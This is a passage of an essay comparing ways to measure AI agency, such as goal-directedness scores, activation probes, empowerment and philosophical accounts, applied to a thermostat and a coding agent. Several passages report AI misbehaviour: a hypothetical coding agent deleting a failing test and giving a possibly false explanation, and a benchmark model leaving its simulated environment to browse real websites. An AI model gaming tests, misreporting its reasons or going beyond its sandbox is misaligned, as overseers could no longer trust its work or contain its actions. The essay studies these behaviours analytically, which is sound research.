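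Some evidence suggests that the scores carry over between tasks. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. The order was also similar, apart from some of the Gemini models, when the researchers compared how many measurements each model took or how persistently it rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. But all these tasks involve stacking or measuring blocks, and the four main ones share several steps. Everitt and colleagues say that establishing goal-directedness as a robust concept would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. Their method would be hard to extend that far because it needs tasks that divide neatly into steps.

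### Looking for goals in a model's activations

An alternative is to examine the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes while processing an input. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, do this without first guessing a particular goal. They compare picking a policy at random with picking a reward function at random and then finding a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's goal-directedness is the probability of getting it the second way divided by the probability of getting it the first way.

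Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of both sorts of policy instead of calculating these probabilities. If the classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means a score of 4. They also use sparse rewards, which are close to zero in most situations, because a policy that does well on them probably has to look further ahead.

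They first tested this on 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in the same state forever, which random policies did more often. Goal-directed policies also tended to keep more states within reach. A neural network did no better than a much simpler logistic regression classifier.

For language models, Xu and Rivera replaced rewards with training losses. They trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B on maths problems, scoring some copies on every token (a word or part of a word) and others on a single random token per sequence. They trained a classifier to tell the two groups apart by their activations. The classifier also worked on copies trained with a different set of maths problems, and it placed models scored on ten tokens between the two groups.

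This shows that the classifier can detect how densely the developers scored a model during training. The connection to goals is much less clear. A model that learns from one token per sequence gets less feedback than a model that learns from all of them, but the experiment doesn't show that it plans further ahead. The classifier might only be detecting how much the training changed the model. As Rajcic and Søgaard observe, approaches like this depend on choosing good examples of goal-directed systems and on the classifier generalising from them.

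### Comparing a model's actions with its internal map

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) study both behaviour and activations in a simpler setting. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to move one step at a time through a maze to a goal square, with the whole maze shown as text. The model's share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% in the smallest mazes to 78.7% in the largest, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference.

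The model could also handle a goal that was a means to another. When it needed a key to open a door, it collected the key and reached the goal every time. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suspect the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. A score based only on the goal in the prompt would count these detours as errors without showing that they led towards the key.

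To find out what the model represented internally, the researchers trained probes to identify each square of the maze from the model's activations. The best probes were right about 70% of the time. They located the model's position and the goal to within two squares on average, but were less accurate about walls. The researchers then calculated which moves would be best if the map decoded by the probes were correct. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were optimal on this map.

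Arghal and colleagues infer that many failures came from inaccurate beliefs rather than a lack of goal-directedness. This is a plausible way to separate ability from effort without testing each step of the task, but the evidence is mixed. Some mistakes would match a wrong map by chance, since two of the four possible moves are often equally good. The model's moves were also optimal on the decoded map 82.5% of the time, compared with about 87% in the real maze, so the decoded map was a slightly worse guide to its behaviour.

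The researchers attribute this difference to forcing the blurry map to show a single location each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several candidate locations, the maps accounted for more moves than the real maze did. But more candidates also give each move more chances to count as optimal.

They also looked for plans, training a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The decoder predicted the next move correctly 66.5% of the time using activations from after the model had written out its reasoning, compared with 41.5% using activations from before. For sequences of five or more moves, the earlier activations gave more accurate predictions. The decoder got the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases, whereas random guessing would succeed in about 0.1%. Random guessing is a weak baseline, though, because a decoder that had learned only that paths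 tend to go straight would also beat it.

The main open question is whether the model uses the decoded map to choose its moves. If it does, changing the map should change the moves. Arghal and colleagues replaced some of the model's activations with ones from a maze where the goal or the model was in a different square. This affected the moves only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, at certain positions in the text. Changing a single layer at the positions where the probes had found the map had no effect. The probes therefore found information that is present in the model, but the experiments don't establish that the model uses it in the form the probes read.

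### Scoring the thermostat

The thermostat's MEG score depends on whether its goal can refer to its own switching. In the record of 100 readings used earlier, 96 were between the two thresholds, and the boiler was on for half of those 96. If the goal is to keep the room between the thresholds while switching as rarely as possible, every choice the thermostat makes is the single best one. The score is then 100 × ln 2, or about 69 nats, the highest possible.

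But allowing goals about a system's own actions makes high scores too easy to get. If the goal concerns only the temperature, the score cannot exceed about 2.8 nats, because only the four readings outside the thresholds can add to it. At any temperature between the thresholds, the thermostat heats the room half the time, and the goal doesn't help predict when.

Oddly, breaking the heating with Kenton and colleagues' altered heater would raise the score to 69 nats. The switch would stay closed as the room got ever colder, which is the worst possible choice at every reading, so the thermostat's behavior could be predicted perfectly from the temperature goal. Giving negative scores to policies that do worse than chance would avoid this result.

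Everitt and colleagues designed their score for language models, and it is hard to say what abilities a thermostat could fail to use. If its thresholds count as part of its ability, the thermostat always does everything it can and scores 1. If its ability is only to sense and switch, it scores less than 1, because thresholds closer to 20 °C would control the temperature better.

The thermostat is much easier to look inside than a language model. It stores the set temperature, and turning the dial reliably changes what it does. Arghal and colleagues could not find this kind of causal evidence for their decoded maps. Yet few people would say the thermostat has a rich form of purpose. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that rates purpose by how stable a system's goal remains when instructions are ambiguous or someone tries to redirect it. The lowest level is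 for systems that have no representation of a goal and only react. The thermostat only reacts, but it stores a target, so it doesn't quite fit even the lowest level.

### Scoring the coding agent

In the earlier example, the coding agent chose from 200 files at each of ten steps and always opened one of the two most sensible. Its MEG score for repairing the date function would be 10 × (ln 200 − ln 2), or 46 nats, out of a possible 53. The score for making the tests pass would be the same if that goal favoured the same files. MEG would therefore show that the agent's choices were far from random, but not which of the two goals it was pursuing. Like Orseau and colleagues' method, MEG would depend on an expert's judgement of which actions were sensible.

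The capability-relative score seems more practical. Suppose the agent finds the faulty function in 90% of trials, and repairs a faulty function it is shown in 80%. If these abilities are independent, it should complete 72% of full repairs. If it completes only 54%, its score is 0.54 / 0.72, or 0.75, assuming that random edits never work. But the 72% estimate may be too low, because an agent that looks in the wrong place can run the tests, notice that they still fail and try again. An agent that is good at this could score above 1.

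Probes could help to explain why the agent deleted a failing test, which its behaviour alone did not show. If developers could read from the agent's activations whether it had judged the test sound or faulty, they would know whether it had acted on a mistaken belief. To train such a probe, they would need many labelled examples of sound and faulty tests. They would also have to show that the judgement the probe detected affected the decision to delete the test. Outsiders could not do this without access to the model's activations.

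## Measuring how much a system can influence what happens next

MEG and the capability-relative score both measure a system against a goal, and many of their problems come from having to choose that goal. Without choosing a goal, researchers can instead measure how much a system's actions can change what happens next.

### Empowerment

In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much a system can influence what happens next, because utility functions have to be designed and adjusted case by case. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry to its own later observations. In *Keep Your Options Open* (2008), they describe it as essentially the options "available and visible" to an organism.

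The definition starts from mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. For actions A and later observations O,

I(A; O) = Σ p(a) × p(o | a) × log₂(p(o | a) / p(o)),

where the sum runs over all pairs of an action and an observation. This value depends on how often the system takes each action. A system that always does the same thing conveys no information, however powerful its tools are. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the highest value over every possible way of choosing actions:

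Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O).

Suppose a switch has two settings, light and dark, but one time in four it does the opposite of the setting someone chooses. If they choose each setting half the time, the uncertainty about the light is 1 bit. Knowing the choice reduces this to 0.25 × log₂ 4 + 0.75 × log₂(4/3), or 0.81 bits, so the choice conveys about 0.19 bits. No other mix of choices conveys more. Choosing "light" 90% of the time, for example, conveys only 0.07 bits.

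| How often the switch does the opposite | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|
| Never | 1 |
| One time in four | 0.19 |
| Half the time | 0 |
| Always | 1 |

A switch that always does the opposite of what it should has the same empowerment as a reliable one, because anyone who knows about the fault can still get either result. A thermostat would therefore keep its empowerment if its heater were altered to cool the room, as in Kenton and colleagues' example, even though the thermostat never adapts to the change.

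Because empowerment is a maximum over possible policies, it describes a system's situation more than its behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which applies the measure to people, notes that the maximising policy is used only to score a state and does not predict what the person will do.

### The time span and the sensor

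Calculating empowerment requires choosing how far ahead to look and which observations to count. With a fixed number of actions available at each step, the upper limit on empowerment over T steps is T × log₂(number of actions), so it grows with the time span. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of observations explicit with a sensor that selects which parts of the future state enter the calculation.

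The thermostat shows how much these choices matter. Suppose the room starts at 20 °C, warms by 0.1 °C per minute when the boiler is on, and cools by 0.1 °C per minute when it is off. Nothing here is random, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinct final readings the sensor can give.

| Sensor reads to the nearest | After 1 minute | After 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 0 bits | 3.7 bits |
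| 0.1 °C | 1 bit | 5.0 bits |

This calculation does not use the thermostat's thresholds, so a device that flipped the same switch at random would get the same scores, as would one designed to make the householder uncomfortable. Empowerment can be measured without assuming anything about a system's goals, so it cannot distinguish a system that pursues a goal from one that merely has options.

For the coding agent, a command that opens one of 200 files, each with different contents, can convey log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. But if the only observation that counts is whether the tests pass at the end, even a long sequence of commands can convey at most 1 bit. If the user has to approve each step, the user becomes part of the channel between the agent and the files. A user who approves everything leaves the agent's empowerment unchanged, but directness of impact falls as soon as the user turns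 approvals on.

### Three levels of agency in a T-maze

*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) uses empowerment to distinguish zero, intermediate and high agency. Active inference is a theory from neurobiology in which a system has beliefs about the hidden state of the world and preferences about what it will observe. It chooses actions it expects to bring preferred observations or reduce its uncertainty.

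In the maze used by Wilson and colleagues, an agent can enter the left arm, enter the right arm or visit a cue. One arm contains cheese and the other gives a shock, and the cheese is equally likely to be in either. The cue shows which arm has the cheese. An agent that enters an arm can't leave, so it sees the same thing from then on. Wilson and colleagues set the agent's beliefs about the maze correctly by hand, then compared its empowerment at the start with its empowerment after each kind of first move.

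| Situation | Distinguishable options | Empowerment in bits | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | Intermediate agency |
| After going left or right | 1 | 0 | Zero agency |
| After visiting the cue | 3 | 1.585 | High agency |

At the start, going left and going right are effectively one option, because each brings cheese or a shock with equal probability. After seeing the cue, the agent knows what each arm contains, and all three actions lead to different observations. This supports Wilson and colleagues' claim that exploring can increase empowerment.

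The three labels are less convincing as a way to classify systems, because they can all apply to one agent at different moments. An agent that visits the cue and then eats the cheese goes from intermediate to high to zero agency in two moves, reaching zero when it achieves its goal. Wilson and colleagues nevertheless draw conclusions about governance from the labels, suggesting that zero-agency systems respond only to physical constraints, whereas high-agency systems need controls that work on their preferences. A regulator following this advice would have to change how it controls the same agent each time the agent moved between these two categories.

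The values above measure potential empowerment, meaning what the agent could do if it were free to choose anything, regardless of what it wants. Actual empowerment takes the agent's preferences into account, but this lowers the score of an agent that knows what it wants. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a footballer in front of an open goal, who could send the ball anywhere but wants to score and so has only one real option. They point out that an agent that loves cheese always has zero actual empowerment in the maze, since it always visits the cue and then goes to the cheese.

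The results also depend on the sensor. In a standard software version of the maze, the agent observes its position as well as the reward and the cue, which gives 24 possible observations. Every action then leads to a different observation, so empowerment is at its maximum from the start and the three levels disappear. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations the agent has preferences about. That would probably help, but it would again require knowing the agent's preferences.

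### Estimates for language-model agents

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, calculate what they call effective empowerment, the average information that an agent's action carries about a later state when the agent follows its own policy, without maximising over all possible policies. To estimate it, they train a neural network to recognise which later observation followed a given moment, with and without the action as input. The more the action improves recognition, the higher the estimate of the agent's influence. The network works on numerical representations of text, so it can treat two descriptions of the same situation as similar.

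They first checked the estimates in a gridworld and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate empowerment directly. The estimates agreed well with the calculated values. Stopping the agents from reasoning in writing before they acted cut their empowerment from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the gridworld and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the puzzle.

Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and Qwen2.5-32B on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. Empowerment rose with task performance on three of the four types of site, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.94. The exception was the shopping site, perhaps because the tasks there were hard in a different way, requiring reasoning about prices. On the simulated Reddit, Qwen's empowerment was about as high as that of GPT-4o-mini and o3, although it did badly at the tasks. In 40% of its runs, it had left the simulation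 and browsed real websites.

The measure also failed on a customer-service benchmark. All three models tested did very poorly on the retail tasks, and the smaller ones scored higher on the measure because they invented many different invalid commands and got many different error messages. These results show the random switch problem in measured data, since varied consequences again looked like control.

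The most useful result may be about single actions. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration site, so the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page. GPT-4o logged in during 137 of 182 runs. The estimated mutual information averaged 0.27 bits for typing valid credentials and −0.09 bits for typing invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the second figure reflects error in the estimate. A monitor could use such jumps to detect an agent gaining access to something important, even if no one had listed the dangerous actions in advance.

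These were all benchmark runs in test environments. No published study seems to have calculated empowerment for a deployed language-model agent, such as a coding agent working on a company's own software. Song and colleagues need many runs to estimate empowerment, and they used different tasks to get varied behaviour. An agent that always took the same action in a given state would score zero, like the cheese-lover in the maze.

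### Plasticity

A system with plenty of influence might still ignore everything it observes. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, define plasticity as the influence that runs the other way, from a system's observations to its later actions:

- empowerment = max over agents of I(A → O);
- plasticity = max over environments of I(O → A).

The arrow stands for directed information, which counts only influence from earlier events to later ones. I(A → O) measures how much the actions so far help predict each new observation when the earlier observations are already known. The observer can restrict either maximum, even to a single agent in a single environment.

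Because an agent and its environment exchange signals, the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker and each is the other's environment, Alice's plasticity equals Bob's empowerment.

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent's empowerment and plasticity, measured in the same environment over the same stretch of time, cannot together exceed a fixed limit. In ten rounds with two possible actions and two possible observations, the limit is 10 bits. The more an agent determines what it will observe, the less it can learn from observing it. Their example is a mouse in a corridor of rooms, each with a light and a lever. At one end, the lever does nothing and a coin toss controls the light, so the mouse has no control but receives the most new information. At the other end, the mouse controls the light completely and learns nothing from it. In a simplified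 version of the middle room, the lever controls the light half the time and a coin toss controls it otherwise. The light then matches the mouse's choice three times in four, as in the 0.19-bit switch example.

The trade-off applies only within the same period, so an agent can learn first and act later, as a coding agent does when it reads files before editing them. An agent whose signals are whole pages of text may also be far from the limit.

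Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. Whether a thermostat qualifies depends on how one reads the definition. If the maximum covers every device that could use the same sensor and switch, empowerment is above zero, and nearly any such device qualifies. If the calculation covers only the thermostat itself, its empowerment is zero, because its past readings already determine its action, which therefore adds no information. The coding agent avoids this result only because it chooses its outputs partly at random. If it always picked the most probable output, its empowerment would be zero, though it might repair the same bugs.

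Abel and colleagues acknowledge a similar oddity in plasticity, which is always zero in a deterministic environment. If every command in a repository has a fixed result, the coding agent has no plasticity there, even when it reads an error message and changes course. An observer could get a positive value by treating the choice of bug as random. Abel and colleagues suggest instead measuring how much observations influence an agent's memory or internal state, which might better fit the ordinary idea of learning.

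### Three classes of information processing

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour alone is a poor guide to agency, because very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. They sort systems by how they transform their inputs:

- Class I systems react without memory, and someone who knew how the system worked could recover the input from the output, apart from noise;
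- Class II systems have internal states, so past inputs affect the response, but the rule for transforming inputs stays fixed;
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

Under this proposal, belonging to Class III is necessary but not sufficient for a system to be an agent. To show how the classes differ, Kagan and colleagues simulated three devices and plotted output against input. The plot for a simple switch showed no memory. A memristor is an electrical component whose resistance depends on its past voltage or current, so its plot formed a steady loop. A modified memristor that slowly adjusted its own sensitivity produced a loop that drifted over time.

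Kagan and colleagues call the simple switch a thermostat, but it turned on and off on a fixed timetable regardless of its input. They put on/off thermostats in Class I and "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, in Class II. The household thermostat seems to belong in Class II, because at 20 °C its boiler may be on or off, depending on which threshold the room crossed last, and a plot of the boiler's state against temperature would form a loop. The household thermostat fails the condition for agency in either class.

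The coding agent is harder to classify. If its weights are its rule and the transcript is its state, it has memory and a fixed rule, so it is in Class II. If the transcript is part of the rule, every output changes how the agent will treat the next input, so it is in Class III. Kagan and colleagues list recurrent neural networks in Class III, although these can also run with fixed weights. Their modified memristor is ambiguous in the same way, since its adjustable sensitivity could count as another internal state governed by fixed equations. Without a rule for separating a system's state from its transformation rule, we cannot use the hierarchy to determine whether the coding agent meets the condition.

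### Agency as impact

Some philosophers of technology focus on the influence a system actually has, whatever its capacities. On the view that agency is impact, an agent is anything that affects the activities and decisions of the people who call it an agent. A die is an agent when someone rolls it to decide where to go on holiday. An asteroid that hits a planet in another galaxy is not, because it affects nobody here. An ultrasound scanner is an agent for a doctor who relies on its images but not for a colleague who ignores them.

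This view allows agency at several levels at once. A radar system can be an agent because it affects its operator. The radar and operator together can be an agent because they affect a commander, and the whole military unit can be one because it shoots down missiles. Influence can pass through six channels: setting goals, sensing, evaluating information, acting, designing and regulating. A system with more impact has more agency, even if the impact is indirect, so a diagnostic program that only gives advice may have more agency than the doctor who always follows it.

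The thermostat is then an agent in a house where people rely on it for heat, and it stops being one when they switch it off. Its agency comes mainly from sensing and acting. The coding agent is an agent for a user who keeps its repairs, but not for one who discards the same repairs unread. If the user who keeps them also accepts its diagnosis without checking, the coding agent may have more agency than that user, even though the user set the goal.

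This view fits the way people depend on technology, and it doesn't count options that a system never uses. But a system can qualify without pursuing anything, as the die example shows. The view also has no unit of impact and no weights for the six channels, so we can't use it to calculate how much more agency a coding agent has when it repairs a payment system than a thermostat has when it keeps a hospital ward warm.

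## Accounts that require beliefs, reasons or a self to maintain

Most philosophers of action require more of an agent than impact, which even a die can have. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises the standard view, an agent must act intentionally, on the basis of mental states such as beliefs and desires. For example, a householder acts intentionally when she turns up the thermostat because she wants to be warmer and believes that the dial controls the heating. If she knocks the dial with her elbow by accident, she doesn't act intentionally, even though the room warms just the same.

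*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) applies this view to artificial agents, suggesting that they lack genuine agency because they are not known to have mental states of the usual kind. However, going from "not known to have" to "lack" is a large step, because there is no agreed test for beliefs in a machine.

### Dung's agency profile

*Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) treats acting for reasons as one of five dimensions of agency, so a system can have some agency without it. Dung rates a system separately on each dimension and calls the set of ratings its agency profile. Goal-directedness, planning and efficacy (his name for directness of impact) are close to dimensions on Chan and colleagues' list. He leaves out underspecification and adds autonomy and acting for reasons. He also rewords their definition of planning so that it concerns what a system can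 do, regardless of what its developers intended. Every dimension except acting for reasons has a lower and a higher level.

| Dimension | Lower level | Higher level |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | The system keeps seeking or maintaining certain states, and attributing goals to it helps people predict, understand or control it | It represents the value of outcomes and what its actions lead to, and uses both to choose |
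| Autonomy | It can start its own activity | It also relies more on learning than on what its designer built in |
| Efficacy | It acts on a physical or virtual environment while a human supervises | It acts successfully on the physical world without human help or monitoring |
| Planning | It has learned that some outcomes are useful for reaching later ones | It makes coherent plans over long periods |

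Psychologists already test animals for the higher level of goal-directedness. In an outcome devaluation experiment, a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then makes the food unpleasant, for example by pairing it with nausea. If the rat presses less when it next sees the lever, before it can learn what pressing now brings, its behaviour depends on the value of the outcome. A rat that presses as often as before is acting out of habit.

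Dung's verdicts on actual systems vary by dimension. A pocket calculator has no goals, because it doesn't keep seeking out any state. A chess program does, since an observer can sometimes understand its moves better by supposing that it wants to capture the queen. He thinks a large language model is best predicted by attributing to it the goal of predicting text accurately. But ChatGPT lacks even minimal autonomy because it waits for a prompt, and a language model without tools lacks efficacy because it only produces text. Video-game systems start their own activity but have low efficacy, since their world is virtual. Reinforcement learners plan at least minimally, because they are trained on the total reward over an episode and not just the reward for the next step.

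Dung holds that a system must be at least minimally goal-directed to be an agent. A robot that picks its movements at random might start on its own and affect its surroundings, but its actions would have no purpose. His rule for comparing two systems overall amounts to Strong Pareto, and he accepts that it leaves many pairs unranked.

The thermostat and the coding agent are one such pair, although Dung rates neither. The thermostat restores a temperature after a disturbance, so it seems to have minimal goal-directedness. It switches itself on and off all winter, which gives it minimal autonomy, and it heats a physical room without help, which gives it high efficacy. It does no planning. The coding agent is far ahead on planning, but like ChatGPT it waits for someone to give it a task, so it lacks minimal autonomy. Its efficacy is low because files are a virtual environment, even when it runs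 unattended and even if one of its edits shuts down a hospital's booking system.

The autonomy result looks like a fault in the scale. The model inside the coding agent learned almost everything it can do, as the higher level requires, but Dung counts learning only in systems that can also start themselves. A timer that submitted the same task every night would supply the missing ability without changing the model. Dung assumes that each dimension is unified, but self-starting and learning seem to be separate properties.

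He defends the five dimensions as useful. They don't exclude artificial systems by definition, researchers can test for them, earlier writers have linked each to agency, and a profile is more informative than a yes-or-no answer. These are good reasons for having a profile, but they don't show that it should have exactly five dimensions, since underspecification would seem to pass the same tests.

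### What acting for reasons requires

Dung calls the fifth dimension intentionality. It starts with beliefs, for which he borrows an account that Newen and Starzak developed for animals. A system has beliefs if it has informational states that:

- are sufficiently separate from its motives, and can combine with different motives and with other informational states;
- have some internal structure, typically with parts that represent objects or properties;
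- respond to new information, help to sort it into categories, and change in the light of new evidence.

The thermostat's temperature reading fails the first condition because it can only open or close one switch. The coding agent might meet it. If the agent has registered that a certain file handles leap years, it should be able to use this whether a user wants the function repaired, deleted or only explained.

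To act for reasons, a system must have beliefs that are reasons *for the system*. Calculations in a person's brain guide the movement of her hand, but she can't reflect on them, and it would be odd to call them her reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can represent its reasons as reasons, think about them, and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether simpler abilities would be enough. He also assumes that none of this requires conscious experience, which many philosophers would deny. He makes this assumption partly so that people can say which systems are agents without first settling which are conscious, and he concedes that it may be false.

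Acting for reasons is the hardest of the five dimensions to observe. A log shows who started a run and who approved each action. Planning is visible in performance on long tasks and sometimes in the algorithm, as in AlphaGo's search. To establish that a system acted for a reason, an observer has to find an internal state and show that it can combine with other goals, that it caused the action, and that the system could have rejected it on reflection.

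Wilson and colleagues also ground action in beliefs and desires. They further require that the action be coherent given the system's model of the world and that it be causally traceable. With the last requirement, they include in the definition some of the evidence that an observer using Dung's account would have to look for.

### Butlin on learning from consequences

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, requires much less. He begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's view that behaviour is action if a system has learned to produce it in response to an internal state, partly because that state indicates something about the environment. A bird that has learned to eat red pellets acts in this sense, because its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view.

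Butlin objects that this would make AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, an agent. AlexNet learned to label pictures by comparing its answers with the correct ones. It has internal patterns that indicate pandas and has learned to answer "panda" when they occur, but it isn't pursuing anything. Butlin therefore adds that the learning must be sensitive to instrumental value, meaning that the system must come to produce outputs because they change its later inputs in ways that help it do well over a whole episode.

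Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, shows how this can happen. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a discount on later rewards.

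Suppose reading a file earns nothing but makes possible a repair worth 10, while guessing at an edit earns 1 and ends the episode. All estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each update removes the whole error. After one successful repair, the estimate for repairing is 10. The next time the system reads the file, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. Its estimate for reading rises to 9, while its estimate for guessing is at most 1, so it has learned to read first because reading makes the repair possible.

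| System | Agent for Butlin? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | It has learned nothing |
| AlexNet | No | Its outputs have no effect on its later inputs |
| Atari player that uses Q-learning | Yes | It learns which actions lead to later rewards |
| The same player after engineers stop its learning | Yes | Its outputs still result from that learning |
| Planner with a model supplied by a programmer | No | It has learned nothing |
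| Copy that learned to imitate the Atari player from examples | No | Its own learning took no account of consequences |
| Language model that has learned only to predict the next word | No | During training, its outputs did not affect its inputs |

The fourth row conflicts with Kenton and colleagues' account, under which a frozen policy generally isn't an agent. Their account depends on what a system would do if its actions had different effects, while Butlin's depends on how the system came to act as it does.

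The copy in the sixth row could behave exactly like the original, so no behavioural test would distinguish the agent from the non-agent. Butlin accepts this, and even accepts that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not immediately be an agent. Many people will see that as a reason to reject the theory. He replies that agents can succeed or fail, and that something has to set the standard. He argues that a history of learning from consequences gives a whole system a goal, much as the heart's function is to pump blood because natural selection preserved hearts for doing so.

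Whether the coding agent is an agent then depends on how it was trained. If its developers only trained it to imitate records of programmers at work, it isn't one. If they also let it attempt whole repairs and rewarded it when the tests passed, its outputs affected its later inputs and it probably is one. Sripada claims more generally, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, that reinforcement learning is the basis of agency in artificial systems. A user can't tell which training the coding agent had by watching it work. Butlin thinks reinforcement learners become agents gradually as learning explains more of their outputs, so a model trained mostly by imitation, with a little reinforcement learning added, might be only slightly an agent.

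In the later *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) makes the bolder claim that systems using a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons, because they represent facts that count in favour of their actions. Dung replies that this is only the higher level of goal-directedness, and that philosophers have traditionally meant something more demanding by a reason. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) takes a similar ability, modelling the results of one's possible actions, to be the essential property of agency in general. That would exclude many of Butlin's minimal agents, since basic Q-learning stores the values of actions without modelling their results.

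### Systems that maintain themselves

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) argues that most definitions take the agent for granted. If an observer decides which parts of the world belong to the system, that observer must already be an individual, and using a second observer to explain the first one's individuality starts an infinite regress. The paper concludes that an agent has to distinguish itself from its surroundings, which is the first of the paper's three conditions for agency.

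The second is that the agent is the active source of what happens between it and its environment. They considered defining this by who supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and is still acting. Nor do statistical measures of influence settle it, because someone diving off a cliff and someone falling off it move in much the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues focus instead on who changes the terms of the interaction. If S is the state of the system and E the state of its environment, then

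dS/dt = F(S, E) and dE/dt = G(S, E)

treat the two sides alike. An agent can sometimes also change p, one of the conditions under which these equations hold, by an amount Δp = H(S) that depends on its own state. The diver does this when she pushes off and exchanges solid ground for free fall.

The third condition is that the interaction is subject to the system's own norms, so that the system itself can fail. The examples show how a case can meet two of the conditions without being an instance of agency.

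| Case | Individual | Active source | Own norms | Agent in this case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming to regulate its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The bacterium meets all three because of how it is organised. Each of its chemical reactions depends on the others and would run down without them. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the bacterium whatever anybody thinks, and it moves to stay in the good ones. Barandiaran and colleagues define an agent in general as a self-sustaining network of this kind that adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help maintain the network. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces this kind of organisation from protocells to human autonomy.

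On this account the thermostat falls far short of agency, because a householder chose its norm of 20 °C and a freezing room does it no harm. The coding agent seems to fail for the same reasons. Its developers decided that the model, the scaffolding and the transcript count as parts of the system. If it gets the date function wrong, the user loses an afternoon, but the model's weights and the server that runs them are unchanged. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) reach a similar conclusion for a different reason in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, arguing that current AI systems lack genuine agency partly because they operate within the rigid limits of pre-programmed objectives. This describes the thermostat well but the coding agent less well, since users give the coding agent tasks that no programmer foresaw, although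 it doesn't choose those tasks.

One reply is that the biological view doesn't restrict agency to living things. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that being alive is sufficient for agency (at least when an organism has to regulate its interactions) but not necessary, and that habits or patterns of brain activity could also form self-sustaining networks. Their definition may even be too broad. A robot vacuum cleaner drives to its charger because its battery is low, and it can drive only because it has charged. Each process would stop without the other, and the robot adjusts its movements to keep both going. Barandiaran and colleagues would presumably resist calling it an agent, since it doesn't build or repair its parts, but their definition refers to processes that enable one another and doesn't explicitly require a system to make its own parts.

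Another reply, from Butlin's theory, is that learning can give a system a standard of success unrelated to survival. A defender of the biological view could answer that the developers picked the reward. But people also get many of their norms from others, and Barandiaran and colleagues allow this, provided the individual internalises the norm and success or failure affects the individual in some way. The coding agent partly meets that condition, because each failure during training changes its weights, but a failure after release changes only the transcript and the files.

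### Producing the signs without the reasons

People usually find out someone's reasons by asking, but this works poorly with language models because the text they learn from is full of people giving reasons, weighing them and changing their minds. A model trained to continue such text can produce similar text whether or not it has beliefs. Dung lists explicit verbal reasoning among the possible evidence for intentionality in AI systems, along with methods for tracking a system's internal representations. For a language model, the verbal evidence is probably the weaker of the two.

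Kagan and colleagues warn that if people infer agency only from outward behaviour, behaviour becomes the definition of agency in practice, and mimicry counts as real agency. Behaviour can also fail to show an ability, as when the best poker player at the table loses because of bad cards.

Suppose the coding agent deletes a failing test and explains, as a programmer would, that the test covers a feature the company has dropped. To check this, the user could restore the feature and run the task again. If the agent still deletes the test and gives the same explanation, the explanation was not its reason. If it keeps the test, the feature's status affected what it did, but perhaps not through anything like a belief.

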